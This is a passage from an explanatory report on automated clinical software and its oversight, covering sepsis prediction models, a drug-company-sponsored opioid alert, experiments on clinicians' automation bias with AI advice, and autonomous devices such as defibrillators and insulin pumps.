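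The classification service wrongly indicated that no drug belonged to the aspirin group, so the alert recommended a drug from that group for heart patients who were already taking one. Doctors could see the mistake and ignore the alert. The error would have been far more dangerous if the software had acted on its own recommendations, because it would have ordered a second blood-thinning drug for some of these patients. Even with users reporting the problem, the hospital took several weeks to find and fix the cause.

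The silent faults might also have been worse if the software had ordered the tests itself. A doctor who is used to reminders may still remember some thyroid tests when the reminders stop, but she would have less reason to keep track if the software normally ordered every test. A system that acts on its own would therefore need an alarm that warns staff when its activity drops, which the Boston hospital did not have.

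Wright and colleagues also surveyed senior medical computing officers through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports. None was totally confident that existing checks would catch every fault before it reached clinicians. Officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, which would make the proportion too high, but the survey also could not count faults that nobody had found.

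Later cases show that the problem also occurred outside Boston's home-built system. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions from a range of organisations, with both false and missing alerts. A common cause was a list of drug routes that included some that do not carry the drug to the whole body, so a rule meant for tablets might also apply to a cream.

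### Two systems for predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the signs are often unclear. Epic, a medical records software company, offered hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds installed it. Independent testing, the safeguard that failed in this case, came only after the model was in wide use.

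In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and random guessing would give 0.5. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about 12% of the 6,971 stays it flagged involved sepsis.

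Most of the disagreement came from the definition of success. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A model like this can score well on past records and still add little to what doctors already suspect.

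Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do first, and that the threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to flag more possible cases. It also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The point about the threshold answers only the criticism about false alarms, because a higher threshold would reduce them but miss even more than 67% of cases.

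The company's second version, released in 2022, learns from each hospital's own patients and is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, range across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
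| Flagged patients who developed sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

At least 74% of the flagged patients still did not develop sepsis. One health system needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. AAPHelp similarly lost accuracy when it moved to new hospitals. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

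TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University, has a better reputation. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it caught 82% of cases over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. These figures are not directly comparable with Epic's, because clinicians who had seen the alert decided whether it was right. The version described also alerted clinicians only after a sign of organ trouble, which makes false alarms less likely but leaves less time to act.

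The best-known result for TREWS comes from Roy Adams and colleagues (2022). According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. The study did not randomise patients to a fast or slow response. All the patients compared had an alert, so the result concerns the speed of the response and does not show how hospitals with TREWS compare with those without it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, nonetheless describes the work as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

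The gap could arise even if speed made no difference. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of sepsis patients die on well-staffed wards and 16% on overstretched ones. If three-quarters of the fast responses come from well-staffed wards and three-quarters of the slow ones from overstretched wards, 11.5% of patients with a fast response die, compared with 14.5% of those with a slow one. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but they could not adjust for everything that makes a clinician quick or slow. Bias could also hide some of the benefit, since doctors may respond fastest to the patients who look sickest. Early treatment of sepsis probably helps, so some of the benefit may well be real, but the study leaves its size uncertain.

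If the first Epic model had started antibiotics automatically at Michigan, it would have done so in about 6,100 hospital stays without sepsis and about 840 with it. In many of those 840 stays, the patient was already getting antibiotics. Ordering a blood test automatically would be easier to defend, for the same reason as ordering an ECG by default after a risky prescription.

Automatic treatment would also make the model harder to evaluate. The 2026 study counted a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians had ordered a culture of blood or another fluid and given antibiotics. Software that ordered both would help create the evidence that its own alerts were correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may already have caused a milder form of this problem by prompting clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics.

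### An alert that a drug company paid for

Dorsey & Whitney's *$145 Million Settlement Shows the Depth* (2020) explains that Practice Fusion, a record-system company in San Francisco, made its money from drug advertising instead of software sales. It asked a major opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain treatment. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Both companies expected the alert to lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion promoted it to the manufacturer as a good return on investment. Doctors saw the alert presented as clinical advice, although prosecutors said it departed from Centers for Disease Control and Prevention guidelines.

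In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. It admitted to the opioid scheme in a deal that postponed prosecution. The civil settlement covered unproven allegations about thirteen other sponsored arrangements. In some of these, drug companies allegedly chose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it or wrote its text.

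Unlike the amiodarone rule, the pain alert worked as its makers intended, so no test for malfunctions would have caught it. It needed an independent review of its medical content. Federal certification did not include one because it dealt with functions such as exporting patient data, and the government alleged that Practice Fusion had deceived the certifiers about those functions. The settlement required an outside organisation to approve any sponsored decision support before the company could use it.

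The case proves that a company sold influence over medical advice, but it doesn't show how many patients were harmed. Prosecutors said that doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but some of those doctors would have prescribed the same drug anyway.

Doctors could at least refuse what Practice Fusion's alert suggested. If the software had been able to preselect the drug or prescribe it, the manufacturer could have paid for prescriptions instead of suggestions. Override rates would not have exposed the scheme, because each doctor who followed the alert would have counted as a success.

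## Experiments on clinicians who check a machine's advice

People who defend advisory software usually argue that a clinician will catch its mistakes. The nurse in the UCSF overdose had that chance, but she put her doubts aside when the scanner confirmed the dose. One case cannot show how often this happens, so researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and count how many follow it.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A doctor makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice, for example by cancelling a sound prescription because of a false alert. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in 120 medical students who used a simulated prescribing system. When the software failed to flag a prescribing error, the students missed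 more errors than they did with no decision support, an increase of 25% to 33% depending on the task. They also accepted 52% to 66% of false alerts.

### Wrong readings of heart tracings

Many electrocardiograph machines print a diagnosis along with the ECG. In 2003 Tsai and colleagues had 30 physicians read ECGs with or without the computer's interpretation. When the computer had misread the ECG, the physicians made errors in 93 of 180 readings with its interpretation and 78 of 180 without it, according to Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012).

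*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields and pooled four that were similar enough. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In the raw counts, clinicians made the wrong decision 54% of the time with wrong advice and 42% of the time without it. So wrong advice caused about 12 extra errors per 100 decisions, and most of the errors would have happened anyway.

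The estimate is narrower than its frequent citation suggests. Three of the four studies concerned ECGs. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten medication orders, so the computer gave no advice they could have followed. Goddard prefers to count how often clinicians abandon a correct answer after using the software, because this excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. In four other studies, clinicians did so in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of these, doctors switched to the right diagnosis in 12% of cases and away from it in 6%, so the software helped on balance.

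Wrong advice can also affect treatment without changing the diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009), 105 residents interpreted the same ECG, some of them with a false computer reading. The false reading had no measurable effect on their interpretations, but 30% of the residents who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. A hospital that compared only doctors' diagnoses with the computer's would have missed this harm. The experiment used only one ECG, so the size of the effect may be unusual.

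Saying they distrust the computer may do little to protect clinicians from its mistakes. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* called ECG software "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and several had learned in training to ignore it. The doctors misled in the experiments were a different group, but this attitude seems to be common, and they had probably heard similar warnings.

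### Experience and explanations

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

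| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. However, nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, and correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column. The gap between the columns therefore reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the suggestions did not come from a real product, so the figures are weak evidence of error rates in practice.

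Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak spots in the brain's arteries). When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63%. Very experienced readers still rated 63% as unremarkable. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few to show that experts are immune.

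Regulators have encouraged developers to add explanations so that clinicians can spot a model's mistakes. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help, using 457 hospital clinicians and written cases of acute respiratory failure. An AI model estimated the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some cases, the researchers substituted a biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia because a patient was old. Half the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had supposedly relied on.

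Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were coloured patches on X-rays, which leave clinicians a lot to interpret. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

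Bad predictions did about four times as much harm as good ones did good. If a share *w* of the predictions came from the biased model and the rest from the standard one, the clinicians' accuracy without explanations would change by

2.9 × (1 − *w*) − 11.3 × *w* percentage points

This falls to zero when *w* is about 0.2. By this rough estimate, clinicians would do worse with a tool that was biased in more than one case in five than with no tool, even if they made every decision themselves.

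A language model can explain its answers in sentences, which are easier to follow than a heat map but may be more persuasive. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a misleading answer often failed to improve their answer or made it worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect.

### When the model scores higher alone

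Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. The six cases came from the unpublished set of 105 that researchers had used to test diagnostic programs in the 1990s, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Graders who did not know each physician's group gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

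Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, yet access to it hardly raised the physicians' scores.

Some of the gap comes from how the study was set up. The researchers refined their prompt for GPT-4, while the physicians had to work out how to use it, and more than half of them used such tools less than once a month. The scoring also rewarded thorough written arguments, which a language model produces easily and a busy doctor may skip. The model's score came from only three runs through the six cases, and its advantage over physicians working without it could have been from 2 to 30 points. The result is good evidence that access alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 was the better diagnostician.

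Later trials were more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do next for patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored about six points higher than those without it. For *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work with doctors, giving its opinion either before or after theirs. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Better design and some practice can evidently make doctors more accurate, but doctors with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

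The pattern extends beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the human, but not when it was the AI, where working together made results worse. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the software is wrong.

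Comparing a team with its best member is a demanding test, and there are reasons to involve a doctor besides average accuracy. Suppose a doctor changes ten right answers to wrong ones that harm no one, but stops one fatal prescription. Her average accuracy falls, but her patients are better off. Most of these experiments could not detect such a benefit because they gave every case about the same weight.

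### Errors in a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. They had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, so they should have been unusually alert to errors. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

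Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The loss on the cases with errors was therefore probably about 28 points. The errors lowered scores even though the physicians had been trained, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

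Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues used the model's own errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They built CORA, a tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

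The detailed counts show how well the physicians checked CORA. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those. It was right in the other 644, and they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of those, usually because they had started with a wrong answer and kept it. If they had accepted every answer CORA gave, they would have been right 87.5% of the time.

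In general, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of right ones that she replaces with a wrong answer. The share of wrong decisions after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *r*

Review therefore reduces errors only if *e* × *c* exceeds (1 − *e*) × *r*. In the CORA study, *e* was 12.5%, *c* was 34% and *r* was 10%, so review raised the share of wrong decisions from 12.5% to 17.4%. With the same physicians, review would have helped only if CORA had been wrong more than about 24% of the time.

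That is a harsh way to judge the physicians, because nobody had asked them to approve or veto CORA's answers. A doctor who only had to stop serious mistakes might leave more of the right answers alone, though she might also look less closely. In a clinic, a doctor who disagreed could order a test or call a colleague instead of having to pick another answer. But the example shows that requiring approval before a system acts does not automatically make it safer, and that reviewers' needless changes matter as much as the errors they miss.

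Citations strongly affected what the physicians did. When CORA contradicted a physician's correct answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favourably. Relying on the citations was reasonable, even though they could mislead physicians when CORA was wrong. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in a source and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

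### Why clinicians override alerts but follow wrong advice

Doctors override most drug alerts, yet in these experiments they often follow wrong advice. Part of this contrast arises because override rates cover all alerts, while the experiments look mainly at how people respond to mistakes. Doctors also behave differently with the two kinds of software, and much of that difference comes from how often each kind is right.

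In one group of primary care patients, only about one drug interaction alert in eleven justified prompt action. ECG software is right far more often. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of routine primary care in Sweden, the computer's diagnosis of one of these two heart rhythm disorders was right in 899 of 988 patients (91%). A doctor who dismissed every interaction alert would be wrong about 9% of the time, as would a doctor who accepted every one of these ECG diagnoses. In both cases, careful checking rarely changes the decision. People who have learned this will tend to stop checking, which leads them to override alerts and to accept the ECG software's mistakes (automation bias).

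This also creates a problem for developers, because more accurate software gives people less reason to check it. In a hypothetical example, software is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so 4% of cases still contain an error. A better version is wrong in only 2% of cases, but the reviewer checks it less carefully and catches 20% of the errors, leaving 1.6% of cases with one. Patients are safer with the better version, but the reviewer now prevents 0.4 errors per 100 cases instead of 6. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which highly accurate automation made people worse at noticing its failures.

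Trust depends on the doctor as well as the software. Goddard describes reliance as a trade-off between trust in the system and confidence in oneself, and cites a study in which physicians accepted advice more readily when they were less sure of their diagnosis. A doctor who has just written a prescription has usually made up her mind before the alert appears, while for a resident with a puzzling ECG, the computer's reading may be the first definite answer she sees.

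Alerts and suggested diagnoses also differ in which response takes less effort. Doctors can dismiss an alert with a click and keep their plan, while accepting it may mean writing a new order. Agreeing with a suggested diagnosis is easier than disagreeing, which means finding a better one. Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017) and found automation bias mainly where the advice was hard to verify. In a separate experiment, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked prescriptions less when they had decision support, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the software was wrong. Checking may not be enough, since some participants in such experiments open the information that would expose the error and still miss it.

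The form of the advice can somewhat affect how well people judge when to follow it. Goddard's thesis describes one study in which people followed wrong advice more often when the screen displayed it prominently, and another in which they relied on the system more appropriately when it gave an updated confidence level with each piece of advice. Telling people about a problem also seems to mislead them less than telling them what to do. Training people and holding them accountable have had mixed results. Asking doctors to commit to their own answer first gives them something to compare with the software's answer. CORA's users did this, but they still abandoned their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong.

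### From written cases to real patients

Most of these experiments used short written cases or stored images. As in the early tests of diagnostic programs, a human had already gathered and selected the facts, so the doctors had no chance to notice something about the patient that didn't fit. Goh and colleagues made this point when they warned against using their results to justify diagnosis by AI without a physician. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to a real visit. Physicians interviewed a simulated patient by voice while an AI suggested diagnoses, though the patient was a language model with a script.

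Wrong advice and disease are also far more common in experiments than in clinics. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the mammograms in their main set, and the trial in Pakistan included errors in half of its cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer, whereas nearly everyone in ordinary screening is healthy. Frequent mistakes might make participants suspicious, in which case the experiments understate the problem. But doctors may check more carefully when a real patient could die, in which case the experiments overstate it.

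The Swedish ECG study avoids these objections because it looked back at real care. Primary care doctors did not correct the false diagnosis in 36 of the 89 patients who had one, and 12 of those 36 received blood thinners they did not need. The doctors caught about 60% of the errors, a larger share than CORA's users caught, though the tasks were very different. The study relied on patient records, which may not include every correction.

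In real practice, people also get later chances to notice a mistake, because a blood test may contradict the diagnosis or the patient may come back no better. Experiments that end with the doctor's first answer leave this out. They also leave out the tired reviewer who has just approved 99 sound recommendations in a row. High agreement between doctors and software, which Utah's AI prescribing pilots may report, is therefore hard to interpret if the doctors see the software's decision before making their own.

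### Losing the skill to check

A doctor can catch a machine's mistakes only if she can still do the task herself. In colonoscopy, AI software marks possible polyps on the video during the examination. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of quality, is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

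Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun to use such software. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some before the software was introduced and some after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers suggested that doctors who had become used to the software were less attentive without it.

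A drop of six points would matter to patients, but the study was observational, and a loss of skill may not explain the drop. The study compared different patients over periods of only about three months. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the later period, which is below the earlier rate without it. If skill loss were the only change, the software would probably have made up for more of it. Patients with fewer adenomas or doctors with less time would lower the later rates both with and without AI.

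There is also some evidence that AI can help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better on their own than conventionally trained colleagues. But they studied only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could account for the result. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because software that shows a beginner what to look for might still make an expert less watchful. Skill loss is a plausible danger, and the evidence for it is so far suggestive. To measure it properly, hospitals would have to withdraw the software at random times and compare the same doctors with and without it over several years.

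### Oversight as a task in itself

In most of the experiments, doctors received advice while doing their usual work. Google researchers instead designed a system around a doctor's review of the AI's work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, an AI that interviews a patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. It writes a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads and edits these in an interface built for this review, and decides whether to send the message.

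In 60 scenarios with actors playing patients, the researchers compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who worked under the same restrictions. Independent raters preferred g-AMIE's interviews and drafts, and the final decisions after physician review were also better when g-AMIE had written the drafts. Reviewing took less time than physicians had needed for complete consultations in an earlier study.

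The arrangement has clear advantages over an approval button at the end of a busy visit, because the reviewer has time set aside and can see the evidence behind the plan, and nothing reaches the patient until she has finished. However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the human interviewers, because clinicians do not normally have to withhold all advice while taking a history and they had little practice at it. The better final decisions may also have come more from better drafts than from better checking. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to plant dangerous errors in some drafts and count how many the physicians removed.

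## Medical devices that act without asking

A doctor can review an AI's draft diagnosis, but nobody has time to review the decision to shock a heart that has stopped pumping blood. Regulators have let a few kinds of machines act without a doctor's prior approval. Some treat patients, and others issue results that no doctor has checked.

### Defibrillators and the cost of a false alarm

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin, usually with a wire leading to the heart. It monitors the heart for dangerously fast rhythms in the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. The worst of these rhythms makes the patient collapse within seconds and can kill within minutes, so the device has to act without waiting for approval.

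An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) starts treatment based mainly on whether the heart rate stays above a set rate for a set time, as *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains. Before giving a shock, the ICD may try a burst of rapid pacing, which can end the abnormal rhythm painlessly. A doctor chooses the settings in advance and can later read the device's record of what it did.

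Fast rhythms that start in the heart's upper chambers can also cross the threshold, although they are rarely an immediate threat to life. In an earlier trial, they accounted for more than 80% of inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. These shocks are painful and can set off a dangerous rhythm. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that doctors nevertheless used to program ICDs to react quickly and at fairly low heart rates, because they thought any delay could be fatal.

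Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that assumption in MADIT-RIT (2012), a trial of 1,500 patients who had an ICD as a precaution. They randomly assigned each patient to one of three device settings.

| Setting | When the device treated | Patients with inappropriate treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 34 of 514 |
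| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 16 of 500 |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170 to 199, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 21 of 486 |

At 170 beats a minute, the conventional setting allowed about seven beats before treatment, and the delayed setting allowed 170. Patients with the high-rate setting were 55% less likely to die during the trial than those with the conventional setting. The delayed setting's smaller reduction in deaths could have been due to chance.

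Appropriate treatments also fell, with no increase in harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many of the slower ventricular rhythms end on their own. If so, devices on conventional settings often identified the rhythm correctly but treated it unnecessarily, and accurate detection alone is not enough reason to act.

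The reduction in deaths is less certain than the reduction in needless treatment. Only 50 patients died in the conventional and high-rate groups combined, and the American College of Cardiology called the results hypothesis generating. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues noted in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* that the mechanism is also unclear. Shocks may damage the heart, and the pacing bursts may also do harm. In the earlier trial, patients who had inappropriate shocks were twice as likely to die, but they may have had sicker hearts to begin with.

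A second trial, ADVANCE III, supports waiting longer. The standard setting required 18 of the last 24 heartbeats to be too fast, and the longer setting 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats a minute, the minimum wait is 9 seconds instead of 5.4. Patients with the longer setting had fewer inappropriate shocks and were no more likely to faint.

These results are good evidence that false positives matter more when a machine acts, because nobody is there to override a needless shock. In an editorial on MADIT-RIT, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic advised doctors to favour certainty over speed. He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms, according to *AHA*, Stuart's news article on the trial.

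*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that, with modern settings, about 7% of patients with a defibrillator receive an inappropriate shock within four years. It proposes a phone app that would let patients confirm whether they need treatment. This might spare a patient who feels well an unnecessary shock, but someone who has collapsed can't answer, so the device would have to give the shock if it received no response.

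Public defibrillators, such as those in airports, analyse the heart rhythm through pads on the chest and allow a shock only if they detect a rhythm that a shock can treat. Most then instruct a bystander to press a button, while fully automatic models give the shock themselves. The bystander can check that nobody is touching the patient but usually can't judge the heart rhythm, so she approves the shock without checking the diagnosis.

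### One cycle of an insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin to control their blood glucose. Too much can make them lose consciousness, and too little damages their organs over the years. If the insulin stops altogether, acids can build up in the blood to a life-threatening level, a condition called ketoacidosis.

Control-IQ is software in a pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, describe how it sets the dose. In its normal mode, one cycle runs as follows:

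1. A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading to the pump.
2. The software uses recent readings and the insulin already delivered to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead.
3. If the forecast is below 112.5 mg/dL, the pump reduces the steady background flow of insulin. Below 70, it stops the flow, and above 160, it increases it.
4. If the forecast is above 180, the pump can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour. It calculates how much insulin would bring glucose down to 110 and delivers 60% of that amount.
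5. If the pump receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it goes back to the user's preset flow rates until the connection returns.

Suppose the forecast is 230 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL. A full correction to 110 mg/dL would take (230 − 110) ÷ 40 = 3 units, and the pump gives 60% of that, or 1.8 units.

According to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, the software repeats the cycle every five minutes, which comes to 288 decisions a day. At ten seconds each, approving them would take 48 minutes a day, and the user would have to wake up every five minutes at night. It is therefore impractical for the user to approve each dose in advance, even though few decisions are urgent.

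The limits are stricter for giving insulin than for withholding it. The pump can stop the background flow completely, but it delivers only part of a correction and then has to wait. This makes sense because the pump cannot take back a dose and insulin keeps working for hours, while a short interruption is usually easier to fix.

The pump also lacks information that a person would have. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* warns that Control-IQ does not detect when someone has eaten sugar to treat low glucose, and may respond to the rise with more insulin. Users also have to enter their meals, because insulin acts too slowly for the pump to wait until glucose rises. Such systems are called "hybrid" because the user still makes some of the dosing decisions.

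### Trials, faults and recalls

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led a six-month trial of Control-IQ at seven US university centres. They randomly assigned 112 patients to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and glucose sensor without automatic dosing. All 168 completed the trial.

| | Control-IQ | Pump and sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL), before the trial | 61% | 59% |
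| Time in the target range, during the trial | 71% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, during the trial | 1.58% | 2.25% |
| Patients with severe low glucose | 0 | 0 |
| Patients with ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |

After adjustment, Control-IQ added about 2.6 hours a day in the target glucose range and cut time with low glucose by 13 minutes a day. This is an unusually good result because the software reduced both high and low readings. A cruder program could have reduced one by always giving more or less insulin, but that would have increased the other.

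The trial is less informative about rare harms. The Control-IQ group contributed only about 56 patient-years, so even with no cases of severe low glucose, the true rate could have been as high as about 5 per 100 patients a year. The comparison also somewhat favoured Control-IQ, because the control group's pumps could not stop insulin when a low was coming, a feature that some ordinary pumps already had.

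Patients using Control-IQ reported 17 adverse events, compared with two in the control group, which was half the size. Brown and colleagues suspected that stricter reporting rules for the experimental pump explained much of the difference. Nearly all the events related to high glucose came from failures of the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body, and good dosing software can't help if the insulin doesn't reach the patient.

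In March 2019 the researchers also found a software error that could wrongly stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. They suspended automatic dosing for 33 patients, for a median of 14 days, until the company sent out an update. Nobody had a serious adverse event. The patients could keep using the pump manually, a major advantage over a machine that leaves no way to treat the patient when it is turned off.

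Later results from ordinary use were similar. Breton and Kovatchev followed 9,451 Control-IQ users for a year, and the median time in range rose from 63.6% to 73.6%. The study had no control group, and almost all the users had previously used a pump that stopped insulin before a predicted low. Time below 54 mg/dL rose from 0.10% to 0.15%, an increase of less than a minute a day.

Researchers have also removed the need to enter meals. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* describes a trial in 26 people with type 2 diabetes on dialysis, who used a fully automatic system for 20 days and their usual treatment for another 20. Their glucose was within a slightly narrower target range 52.8% of the time with the automatic system and 37.7% with usual treatment. One patient had severe low glucose during the automatic period, when the closed loop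 was not operating. The trial was too small and short to establish safety, but it suggests that some patients can do without meal entries.

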